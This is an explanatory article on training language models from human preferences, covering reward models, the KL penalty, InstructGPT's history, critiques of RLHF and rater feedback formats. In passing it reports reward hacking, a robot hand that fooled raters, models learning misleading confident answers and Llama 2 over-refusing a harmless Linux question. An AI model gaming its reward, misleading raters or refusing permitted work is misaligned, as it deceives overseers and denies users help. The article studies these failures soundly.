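# The trade-offs in training AI models on human preferences

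## How a model is trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of a language model's answers to shape how the model behaves. People compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model on those comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the other systems built with RLHF. RLHF is the best-known form of preference-based alignment, a wider family of methods that train a model on judgments of which of its answers are better.

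Training on human preferences starts with a base model, a network that has learned from a very large amount of web text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law and where 2009 falls in the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through RLHF and related training, replied with two sentences that named Bush and gave the dates of his presidency. Both models had the fact, but the later training changed how the model used it.

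### Judging instead of specifying

To train a model to give good answers, developers need a way to specify "good". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, which an engineer writes as a formula. This works for a video game that keeps score, but it works badly for a robot that should scramble an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The formula would have to calculate the reward from the robot's sensor readings. Nobody knows how to write that formula, and a rough guess often produces behavior that maximizes the reward without scrambling the egg. It is no easier to write a formula for how helpful a reply is to someone unhappy at work.

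Developers can train a model by having it imitate examples of good behavior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why this is not enough. Someone has to be able to perform the task well, a system that imitates struggles to outdo the person it copies, and people often do not demonstrate the behavior they would want from a machine. Lambert describes a core intuition behind RLHF, which is that both people and AI models find it far easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. Casper and colleagues, however, class people's poor judgment of difficult work as a limit that no version of RLHF can fully remove.

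### From a prompt to a comparison

The standard method comes from InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. One of the paper's sample prompts, "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", will serve as an example of how the method works.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good answers to prompts by hand, and the developers train the base model to predict those answers token by token, using the same loss function as for web text. OpenAI did this with about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from customers. The resulting model replies like an assistant. But this training pushes the model toward one particular wording, and doesn't show it which answers to avoid or which of two acceptable answers is better.

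That information comes from comparisons. The developers have the fine-tuned model answer the career prompt several times. The answers differ because a language model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose the first answer gives five concrete steps, such as asking for a new project or finding a mentor, while the second gives three steps and a paragraph of encouragement. A rater, a person who compares or scores model answers, reads both and picks the first. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up one comparison. It records only which answer the rater preferred, and as Lambert points out, both may be correct or both wrong.

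OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this work and collected rankings on some 33,000 prompts. To save time, it asked them to rank between four and nine answers at once, since ranking four answers gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. The raters had to infer what each customer wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. Pairs of raters agreed about 73% of the time.

### Fitting the reward model

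Raters cannot score every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score in their place. They usually start from the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even when it trained a language model with 175 billion, because that saved computing power and the larger reward models could be unstable in training.

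No rater ever gave the career answers a number. The numbers have to come out of the choices, and the link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y1 beats y2) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y1 and y2 are the two answers, and r1 and r2 are their scores. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

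The formula assumes that each answer has some positive strength p, and that its chance of beating a rival is its share of their combined strength, p1 / (p1 + p2). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the answer's score, and dividing the top and bottom by e^r1 turns the share into σ(r1 − r2). This depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. OpenAI therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

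Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers do this by minimizing the following loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the winning answer and r_l is the score of the losing answer. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below. A comparison changes the reward model more when the current scores predict its result badly. A pair with the winner 3 points ahead has about a twentieth of the effect of a pair with the winner 3 points behind.

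Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily because each answer appears in several of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, this overlap caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass. The team solved the problem by keeping all the comparisons from each prompt together in training.

Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters in their training groups and 69.6% of the choices of raters they had no data from. The raters disagreed with one another about as often as the models mispredicted their choices, so part of the error reflects the raters and not the models. The Bradley-Terry formula treats all such disagreement as noise around one common score, so two raters who want different things affect the fit in the same way as one rater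 who chooses inconsistently.

### Optimizing the policy

In the last step, the developers train the language model itself, called the policy in reinforcement learning. Here the policy is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The developers have the policy answer new prompts (OpenAI used 31,000, with no human labels), score each answer as a whole with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI made these adjustments with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities.

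The reward model is only an approximation of the raters, and a policy can come to write answers that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from where it began. The full objective is to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The policy is π, and the reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from before this step. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. To estimate it, developers sample answers from the policy and average the difference log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The result is zero when both models assign the same probabilities, and it is large when the policy often writes answers that the reference model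 would almost never produce.

The weight β sets the price of that drift. Some papers use the letter for the inverse quantity; here a larger β always means a stronger pull toward the reference model. How much it matters shows in the exact solution of the objective, which Lambert derives:

π*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

The ideal policy, π*, multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that rises with the score. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of the two career answers, and the reward model scores the first 1 point higher. With β at 1, the ideal policy writes the first answer 2.7 times as often as the second. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. A one-point gap, which corresponds to a 73% chance of winning a comparison under the Bradley-Terry formula, can thus become a near certainty in the model's behavior.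 Training moves the model toward this ideal but doesn't fully reach it.

The penalty does not preserve all of a model's abilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered their models' results on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss they call an "alignment tax". Raising β reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on two of the reading tests. Adding a term to the objective that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well worked better. It prevented most of the losses, and raters liked the answers about as much as before.

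Developers can then repeat the cycle by sampling answers from the improved policy, collecting new comparisons, refitting the reward model and optimizing the policy again. At OpenAI, most comparisons used answers from the supervised models, and some used answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

### Origins

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern method to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed learning an objective from qualitative judgments instead of numerical rewards. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the idea to large neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. With 700 of these choices, programs trained without access to the true reward nearly matched conventional reinforcement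 learning on the simulated robotics tasks. Atari was harder. With 5,500 choices, the programs learned substantially on most of the seven games, but with human raters the program never got past the first level of Qbert.

The most striking result was a behavior with no ready-made reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took the researchers less than an hour. Overall, people judged less than 1% of what the programs did, and the reward model scored the rest. But when the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, and none as the program's behavior changed, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so rallies went on endlessly.

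Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, first for continuing text in a given style and then for summaries. In 2022, InstructGPT extended it to whatever prompts customers wrote. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen set of examples in its prompt. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3.

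Raters' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 is strong evidence that training on human preferences produces answers that raters like. Newly hired contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original contractors, so the model had not simply fitted the tastes of 40 people. The evidence that the model improved in general is weaker. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, and it wrote about a quarter fewer toxic passages when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request, it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and it did no better on two tests of social bias.

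The three steps are now part of much longer training procedures. The Allen Institute for AI published the full procedure for Tülu 3 in 2024. It used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning and about a million comparisons, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. According to Lambert, several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one, while the makers of the leading commercial models do not disclose the details.

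### Where the choices arise

Developers make choices at each step of the procedure, starting with what to ask raters. They can request a choice between two answers, a ranking, a score on a scale or a simple thumbs-up, and they also write the instructions that tell raters what to value. These instructions can affect how the model answers. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility.

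Developers also have to choose who compares the answers. OpenAI's contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, and to save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons. Other developers use ordinary users or AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of human raters.

The Bradley-Terry formula is one way to infer a reward from raters' choices. Christiano and colleagues modified it by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. A developer can also skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). The developer then decides how hard to optimize, which includes choosing the size of β, the length of training and whether to gather new comparisons along the way.

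Last, the developers must decide how to test the model, and they can use different criteria from those used in training. While collecting training data, OpenAI told its raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user. For the final evaluation, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness because, according to Ouyang and colleagues, the team really cared about those.

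## Four views of what limits the method

Researchers who study preference-based alignment describe much the same failures but disagree about their cause. Some argue that certain failures are inherent to RLHF and that no refinement will remove them. Others attribute most failures to how developers collect their data and how often they refresh it. Specialists in voting theory attribute the failures to the difficulty of combining the judgments of people who want different things. Some critics argue that human preferences are the wrong target.

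To compare these views, suppose a user writes that their chest has felt tight on the stairs for a week, and asks whether it could be stress. One answer says stress is very likely the cause and suggests rest and breathing exercises. The other says stress is possible, but that chest tightness on exertion can be a sign of heart disease, and tells the user to see a doctor promptly. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer the reassuring answer.

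Optimization can magnify this modest majority, as it did the one-point gap between the two career answers. A 60% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If the reference model is equally likely to write either answer, the ideal policy reassures the user 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

### Limits built into the method

Casper and colleagues make the most systematic case that some limits are built into RLHF. They list 23 problems with it and call 13 of them tractable, meaning developers could reasonably solve them with better methods while still using RLHF. They call the other 10 fundamental, because overcoming them would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Good practice can ease a fundamental problem, but developers have to deal with what remains by not using RLHF or by adding other safety measures.

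Careless mistakes count as tractable. Raters paid per example have a reason to rush, but developers can improve their working conditions and check their work. Missing information is tractable too. In one experiment the survey describes, people judged a robot hand from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of reaching for it, and the raters could not tell the difference. Developers can address this by showing raters everything the policy can observe.

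Full information doesn't help when the task is beyond the raters. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checked a model's summaries with no time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors. They expect the problem to be worst with models that outperform their raters. They also note that a reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what is good for them. An answer that wins approval by sounding confident gets the same reward as one that deserves approval, so training encourages misleading answers wherever people can be misled. Better raters make this rarer, but they still make mistakes, which optimization tends to find.

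Four of the five problems with the reward model are labeled fundamental, compared with two of the six problems with the policy. Reinforcement learning algorithms can improve, but a reward model always has to generalize from a finite sample of fallible judgments made by people who differ.

Casper and colleagues call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft, and their explanations show why. They count models' vulnerability to hostile prompts as tractable, although they concede that nobody has yet achieved guaranteed robustness in practice. They consider the difficulty of capturing one person's values in a reward function only marginally fundamental, because better modeling helps. The fundamental problems also vary in how specific they are to RLHF. Any method that learns from approval suffers when people can be misled, and throughout machine learning, a finite sample fails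 to cover every situation. Casper and colleagues describe a single reward function's inability to represent a diverse society as a limit on AI alignment in general. A developer who gave up RLHF would escape only some of these problems, so calling them fundamental is a better reason to avoid relying on RLHF alone than to drop it. Consistent with this, Casper and colleagues mainly recommend several layers of safety measures that fail in different ways, while warning that other methods may share many of RLHF's weaknesses.

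In the chest-pain case, the type of problem would depend on why the 60 raters chose as they did. If they were rushing, the problem is tractable, and the developer needs better working conditions and checks. If they read carefully and were persuaded by the confident tone, the problem is fundamental. In that case, the developer should still improve the labels, but should also assume that some bad ones will get through and test the finished model on medical emergencies.

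A numerical example from the survey happens to fit this case. Suppose the reassuring answer is worth 1, and every rater sees this. The warning is worth 10, but only 40% of raters notice, and the other 60% score it 0. Even the raters' own scores average 4 for the warning and 1 for the reassuring answer, yet the warning loses 60% of the comparisons.

### Limits of craft

One view is that the method is limited by the craft of building its data, since a training algorithm can only work with the comparisons it receives. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, argues that the research literature concentrates on algorithms and often treats building the data as an afterthought. Song divides this work into three stages: generating the answers, having a person or an AI judge evaluate them, and turning the evaluation into a training signal such as a score, a pair or a ranking.

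Each stage limits the next. Even the best judge can provide little information by comparing two nearly identical answers, or a perfect answer with nonsense. If a judge marks every faulty step in a long answer but the developer merges the marks into one score, the model gets no signal about which steps were wrong. Song concludes that failures often come from weak or distorted comparisons rather than the loss function. A more reliable judge often improves results more than a new training objective does.

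Preference data also goes stale, because each round of training changes the answers a model writes, and comparisons of its old answers become a poorer guide to its new ones. Lambert therefore stresses on-policy data, meaning comparisons between answers from the model in training or a closely related model. Data vendors deliver comparisons in weekly batches. Teams use the first weeks to refine their goals and instructions, and expect to throw out more of the early data than the later data. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback, and found that this efficiently improved both the data and the models (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

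Supporters of this position can also point to a failure that developers have largely corrected. In 2023, Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, and critics blamed "too much RLHF". Lambert thinks blaming the training method is inaccurate. Meta's team had chosen a balance between safety and other abilities, and its data guidelines helped set it. Such refusals have since become less common, and the accepted remedy is to change the training data.

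It is harder to establish how far craft can go. Lambert admits that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented". As of 2026, no developer has released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders cannot check much of what practitioners report. Lambert and Song also do not claim that craft solves everything. Lambert calls over-optimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is a learned model. Song refers readers to Casper and colleagues for the fundamental limits, and describes several trade-offs as structural. For example, a developer can train on a stronger model's answers, which the trained model would rarely write itself, or on the model's own answers, which vary more in quality and can amplify its errors.

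The chest-pain comparison is badly built by Song's principles, because neither answer is both warm and safe, so raters have to choose between the two qualities. The developer should generate a wider range of answers, including a calm and kind one that still sends the user to a doctor. Where goals such as safety and usefulness conflict, Song recommends judging answers on several explicit criteria, so accuracy and tone would get separate marks. A team following Lambert's approach would also look at the raters and their instructions. If most raters still overlooked the danger, the team could rewrite the instructions or hire clinicians, then check whether the next batch was better.

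These steps would probably fix this case, since doctors know which answer is safer. They would help less with questions where well-informed people disagree because their values differ.

### Disagreement as information

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's differing preferences into one decision. They accept that treating disagreement as noise, as the Bradley-Terry formula does, has worked well where raters largely agree. But where raters hold different values, they argue, fitting a reward model also sets how those values are traded against one another, without anyone stating the rule.

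Better data does not remove this rule. Even if a developer knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer to each alternative, and could give every answer any score, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula would still resolve disagreements by ranking the answers exactly as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, does.

Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60 raters who prefer the reassuring answer each gain 1 point from it, and the other 40 each lose 5. The group loses 140 points. If those 40 each lost only 1 point, the group would gain 20, but the developer would see the same 60-40 split. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under the usual models of how people choose, pairwise choices cannot reliably identify the answer with the greatest total benefit, even when there are only two answers. More information from each rater helps, because under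 mild conditions two comparisons per rater are enough to work out what types of rater the population contains and in what proportions.

The survey covers several ways to account for disagreement. A developer can train separate reward models for different groups or adapt the model to each user. Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, replaces the single score with a search for the policy whose answers do best when compared with those of the strongest competing policy.

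These remedies do little for the chest-pain case. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning puts all its weight on an answer that a majority prefers to every alternative, so the model would always reassure the user. A model that reproduced the raters' views in proportion would give the warning only 40% of the time. A personalized model might reassure the users who like reassurance, and Halpern and colleagues themselves note that personalization can reinforce what people already believe.

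Finding out who the 40 raters are and how strongly they feel would be more useful. If they include most of the doctors, or most of the people who have had heart trouble, a single score discards information that the split contains. But whether chest tightness on exertion can signal heart disease is a question of fact, and a vote is a poor way to settle it. Social choice theory is more helpful with questions of value, such as how many people it is acceptable to worry needlessly to catch one more heart attack. Even there, a developer who wants to give some raters more weight than others needs a reason from outside the comparisons.

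### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, look for such reasons outside preferences altogether. They call the dominant approach to AI alignment "preferentist" and break it down into four claims:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a reward function can represent those preferences.
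- Rational agents maximize expected utility (the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability), and developers should design and analyze AI systems by that standard.
- To align an AI system with one person, developers should make it satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- To align it with many people, they should make it satisfy those people's combined preferences as far as possible.

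Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. A person may be unable to rank two options yet not consider them equally good, and no single score can represent this. Preferences also change as people learn, adapt to what is available to them and absorb the norms of those around them. An assistant that serves someone for years may have to choose between that person's earlier and later preferences, and the preferences alone cannot determine which it should follow. Expected utility theory does not help, because it sets no standard for which preferences are acceptable.

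"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that developers align each system with the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. For a general-purpose model, the role is a good assistant, one that does not presume to know what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, understands the values behind a request and respects other people's interests.

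According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, RLHF already works somewhat like this, although researchers describe it differently. OpenAI's contractors judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, rather than which answers they would personally enjoy. Their choices are data from which a model can learn a standard, which is the real target. The distinction matters when what people enjoy differs from what the standard favors. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, but that doesn't settle whether it should, given legal and moral considerations.

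Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for reward models in narrow tasks such as travel planning or math homework, where people can usually weigh cost against quality or time against comfort, and a single score can represent the result. They object to extending that score to a system that advises people across all areas of life.

On this account, the developer in the chest-pain case may have asked the wrong question. "Which answer do you prefer?" invites raters to pick the answer they would like to receive, and many worried people would like to hear that nothing is wrong. The developer should first work out what a responsible source of health information owes its users, which surely includes not explaining away a warning sign. Raters would then judge whether each answer meets that standard, and a majority preference for the reassuring answer would not by itself make that answer right. Zhi-Xuan and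 colleagues also see a case for choosing raters from the people most exposed to a harm, partly because they tend to know more about it.

But raters can overlook the danger when they apply a standard, just as they can when they state a preference, so the limits on human judgment that Casper and colleagues describe remain. Someone also has to set the standard, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give no definitive list for general assistants but expect society to decide collectively. Halpern and colleagues point out that the written principles some developers use to train models also come from combining people's views, and that someone must use discretion when the principles conflict. People may find it easier to agree on what a medical adviser owes a patient than on the best answer to each question, but this remains to be shown. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and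 a research agenda, not as a decisive argument.

### Common ground

The four positions overlap, as do their proponents. Micah Carroll, for example, co-wrote both the survey by Casper and colleagues and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. The most widely shared criticism is of the single score. Casper and colleagues call it a misspecified way to represent a diverse society. Lambert writes that modeling preferences at best compresses many dimensions into one number. Song connects the single score to the alignment tax, because goals that are easy to optimize can crowd out the others. None of these writers proposes abandoning human judgments, and all give reasons to collect better-informed ones in the chest-pain case.

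Some of the remaining disagreement arises because the works set out to cover different things. The table compares these works with the broader survey by Kaufmann and colleagues.

| Work | How it divides the subject | What it leaves out or treats briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Problems with feedback, the reward model, the policy and joint training, each labeled tractable or fundamental | Methods without a reward model, which appear only as alternatives |
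| Kaufmann and colleagues | Types of feedback, label collection, reward model training, policy learning | Language models, which get less space than control and robotics |
| Lambert | Training methods, followed by data, over-optimization and evaluation | An exact recipe for a specific need |
| Song | Generating answers, judging them, turning judgments into training signals | Details of training algorithms, fundamental limits |
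| Halpern and colleagues | The hidden voting rule, its failures, the information comparisons lose, alternatives | Mistakes that most raters share |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Four assumptions about preferences | Engineering problems such as unstable training |

### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to a series of narrower questions, and evidence bears on most of them:

- **How much can richer feedback recover?** Halpern and colleagues show that a second comparison per rater can reveal a great deal. Casper and colleagues regard the trade-off between detail and effort as unavoidable.
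- **Can AI judges stand in for human raters?** Song describes a shift toward AI judges to reduce cost and variability. Casper and colleagues object that someone must first make sure the judge is aligned.
- **When raters disagree, is one side mistaken, or do they want different things?** A developer who assumes error will train the raters better, while one who assumes a difference in values has to decide whose judgments count.
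- **Does it matter whether developers train a separate reward model?** Zhi-Xuan and colleagues direct their criticism at direct preference optimization as well as RLHF.
- **How hard can developers optimize a learned score?** Fresh comparisons correct some of its errors, but Lambert and Casper and colleagues agree that they cannot correct all of them.
- **What happens when raters approve of answers that are wrong or harmful?** Better instructions and expert raters help only as long as somebody can recognize the error.
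- **How can developers tell whether training worked?** Casper and colleagues warn that a test based on human approval shares the blind spots of training based on human approval.
- **Should safety compete with other preferences or stand as a fixed requirement?** A single score lets enough helpfulness outweigh a risk, and a standard tied to the system's role may forbid that exchange.

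## What to ask raters, and what each answer costs

A rater who picks the better of two answers gives the trainer at most one bit of information, and most of the effort goes into reading. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from NVIDIA in which an average pair of answers, with the conversation before it, runs to about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words. After reading that much, a rater could also say how much better the chosen answer is, score each answer, fix the worse one or explain the choice. Whether these extras are worth paying for depends on how much information they add to the choice and on what else the money could buy, such as more comparisons or better raters.

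### Six kinds of judgment

Choosing the better of two answers takes raters little effort, but it doesn't record how strongly they prefer it. A rater who slightly prefers one greeting to another counts as much as a rater who spots a dangerous error. The trainer also cannot tell whether accuracy, tone or length decided the choice. Some companies ask for even less and collect a thumbs up or down on a single answer from ordinary users. Casper and colleagues warn that this free data can be biased, or even planted by someone who wants to damage the model.

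In a ranking task, a rater orders several answers at once. Ranking m answers yields m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, so OpenAI got 36 from nine answers, but that count overstates the information gained. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half the 36 bits that 36 independent comparisons could carry. The task also gets harder as the list grows. According to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, developers often ask only for the best few and the worst few, or for tiers with no order inside them.

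Graded preferences also record how strongly a rater prefers the chosen answer. In HelpSteer3, raters picked one of six grades, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, which forces raters to look for a difference. But people use the grades differently. Grades from Scale AI's raters clustered around "better", while those from raters at another vendor, Translated, clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their raters differently, but Translated's raters may also have had easier prompts, so it is hard to know which grades reflect real differences between the answers. Many developers never use the strength of the preference. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF book, that Anthropic initially collected choices on an eight-point scale but used only which answer was preferred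 to train the reward model.

A numerical score applies to one answer on its own, so the trainer can compare answers to different prompts or discard those below a threshold. Scoring an answer takes more thought than choosing between two, because raters often don't know how to put a number on quality. Casper and colleagues add that scores vary more from rater to rater and shift with the order of the answers. A scale can also be too coarse. In an earlier NVIDIA dataset, many pairs of answers received the same helpfulness score out of five, but raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of those pairs.

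Corrections show the trainer exactly what the rater wanted to change. A developer can treat the edited answer as the winner of a comparison with the original, or as an example to imitate. Editing takes much more effort than choosing between two answers, and the rater's skill limits the quality of the result. For example, a rater who doesn't know that chest tightness can signal heart disease won't add a warning about it.

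Written comments can provide the most information, including the reason for a choice. But people write imprecisely, and customs of praise and criticism differ between cultures. The trainer also has to turn the comments into something a model can learn from. This often means reducing them to a score or a preference, which loses most of the information they contained.

### When comparisons favor the worse answer

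Casper and colleagues' numerical example, which fitted the chest-pain case, shows how the format alone can reverse a result. The reassuring answer, A, is worth 1. The warning, B, is worth 10, but the 60% of raters who overlook its value score it 0.

B loses most comparisons, but its average score is 4, while A's is 1. A reward model trained to predict the average score will therefore score B higher, although still at less than half of what it should. Casper and colleagues describe this as the difference between medians and averages, since comparisons favor answers that do well with the typical rater, even when a few raters value the alternative far more.

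Graded preferences can also put B ahead. Suppose the 40% of raters who notice B's value call it much better, a grade of 3, and the other 60% call A slightly better, a grade of 1. The average is then 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 in B's favor.

Both fixes depend on the scale. If the highest possible score were 2, B would average 0.8 and rank below A. Casper and colleagues cite work showing that scales with a few fixed steps can reverse the true ranking.

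Paying more raters to compare the same pair doesn't help here. If five raters each independently have a 40% chance of noticing B's value, B wins the majority vote only 32% of the time. A single comment saying that the symptom could be a heart problem would be more useful than the extra votes, provided someone at the developer reads it.

### What scores and comments add

Zhilin Wang's team at NVIDIA built both datasets, and the earlier one allows a direct test of several feedback formats. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored two answers to the same prompt, then chose the better one, graded how much better it was, and wrote down their reason. The final dataset had 7,118 pairs. The team trained reward models on each kind of feedback, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts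 that each come with a better and a worse answer.

| Feedback used in training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Choices | 91.5 |
| Choices with strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness scores, then choices with strength | 93.7 |
| Choices, with the model writing its verdict as text | 90.0 |
| Choices and reasons, with the model writing both as text | 88.1 |

Strength helped only when the loss function made good use of it. The successful version multiplied the usual loss by the grade m:

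loss = −m × log σ(r_w − r_l)

A pair marked "much better" therefore counts three times as much as one marked "slightly better". The team also tried subtracting m from the score gap inside the formula, which trains the model to separate the two scores by at least that much. This worked no better than using plain choices.

Training the reward model on raters' written reasons made it worse than training it on bare verdicts in the same format. Wang and colleagues caution that the raters wrote freely, and that a larger dataset or more structured comments might change the result. In the HelpSteer3 work, reward models that wrote their own critiques before scoring beat conventional ones on two benchmarks, though they started from a different base model and needed over a hundred times the computing power per judgment. So reasoning may help a reward model even when imitating raters' explanations does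 not.

The other gaps in the table are small, and RewardBench is a poor way to measure them. The NVIDIA team had stopped using it by 2025 because the leading models scored above 95% and formatting quirks gave away some of the right answers. The raters had scored both answers before choosing, so their choices may have been more careful than quick comparisons would be. The experiment kept the prompts and answers the same but did not control for cost.

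*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* measures how much information each kind of feedback adds, rather than accuracy. The researchers used individual judgments from HelpSteer3 to train a simple classifier, logistic regression, to predict which answer most raters of that pair preferred. The classifier first received only the rater's choice, then also the score (apparently the −3 to 3 grade), and then also the comment, which a small language model had converted into 384 numbers. At each step, the researchers measured how much the added feedback reduced the classifier's uncertainty on data not used for training. The choice supplied most of the information, and scores and comments added "only modest value".

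That result is weaker evidence about the value of rich feedback than it seems. The target is a majority vote that includes the rater's own choice. It also records only which response won, so the strength of a rater's preference can add little. In the A/B example, the best possible prediction on this measure is that A wins. HelpSteer3 had already excluded the pairs on which raters disagreed most, where an explanation might matter most. The conversion into 384 numbers also loses detail, and the analysis did not train a language model on any of the feedback or compare prices.

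The same researchers found that comments carry a good deal of information about the strength of a rater's preference. When the classifier was already given the rater's choice, comments removed 0.89 of a possible 1.58 bits of uncertainty about whether the rater graded that strength 1, 2 or 3. Comments shuffled between raters removed none. A developer who only wants to measure strength can ask for a grade, which takes a second. The survey recommends comments for targeted improvements, such as finding the step where a chain of reasoning fails.

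### How often raters agree

In three early studies that Casper and colleagues cite, raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, 63% to 77% of the time, while two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time.

Newer figures use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. HelpSteer2's raters reached 0.489 on a version that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. If raters choose each answer equally often, the early percentages correspond to an ordinary kappa of 0.26 to 0.54. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but these figures don't suggest that raters agree much more than they used to.

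The published datasets look far more consistent, with a kappa of 0.878 for HelpSteer2's comparisons and 0.890 for HelpSteer3, but much of this consistency comes from filtering. The team collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three closest grades and dropped the pair if those were more than two steps apart. Suppose two of five raters notice a merit in B that is easy to miss and call B much better, while the other three miss it and call A slightly better. The rule discards the two grades for B and records a unanimous preference for A.

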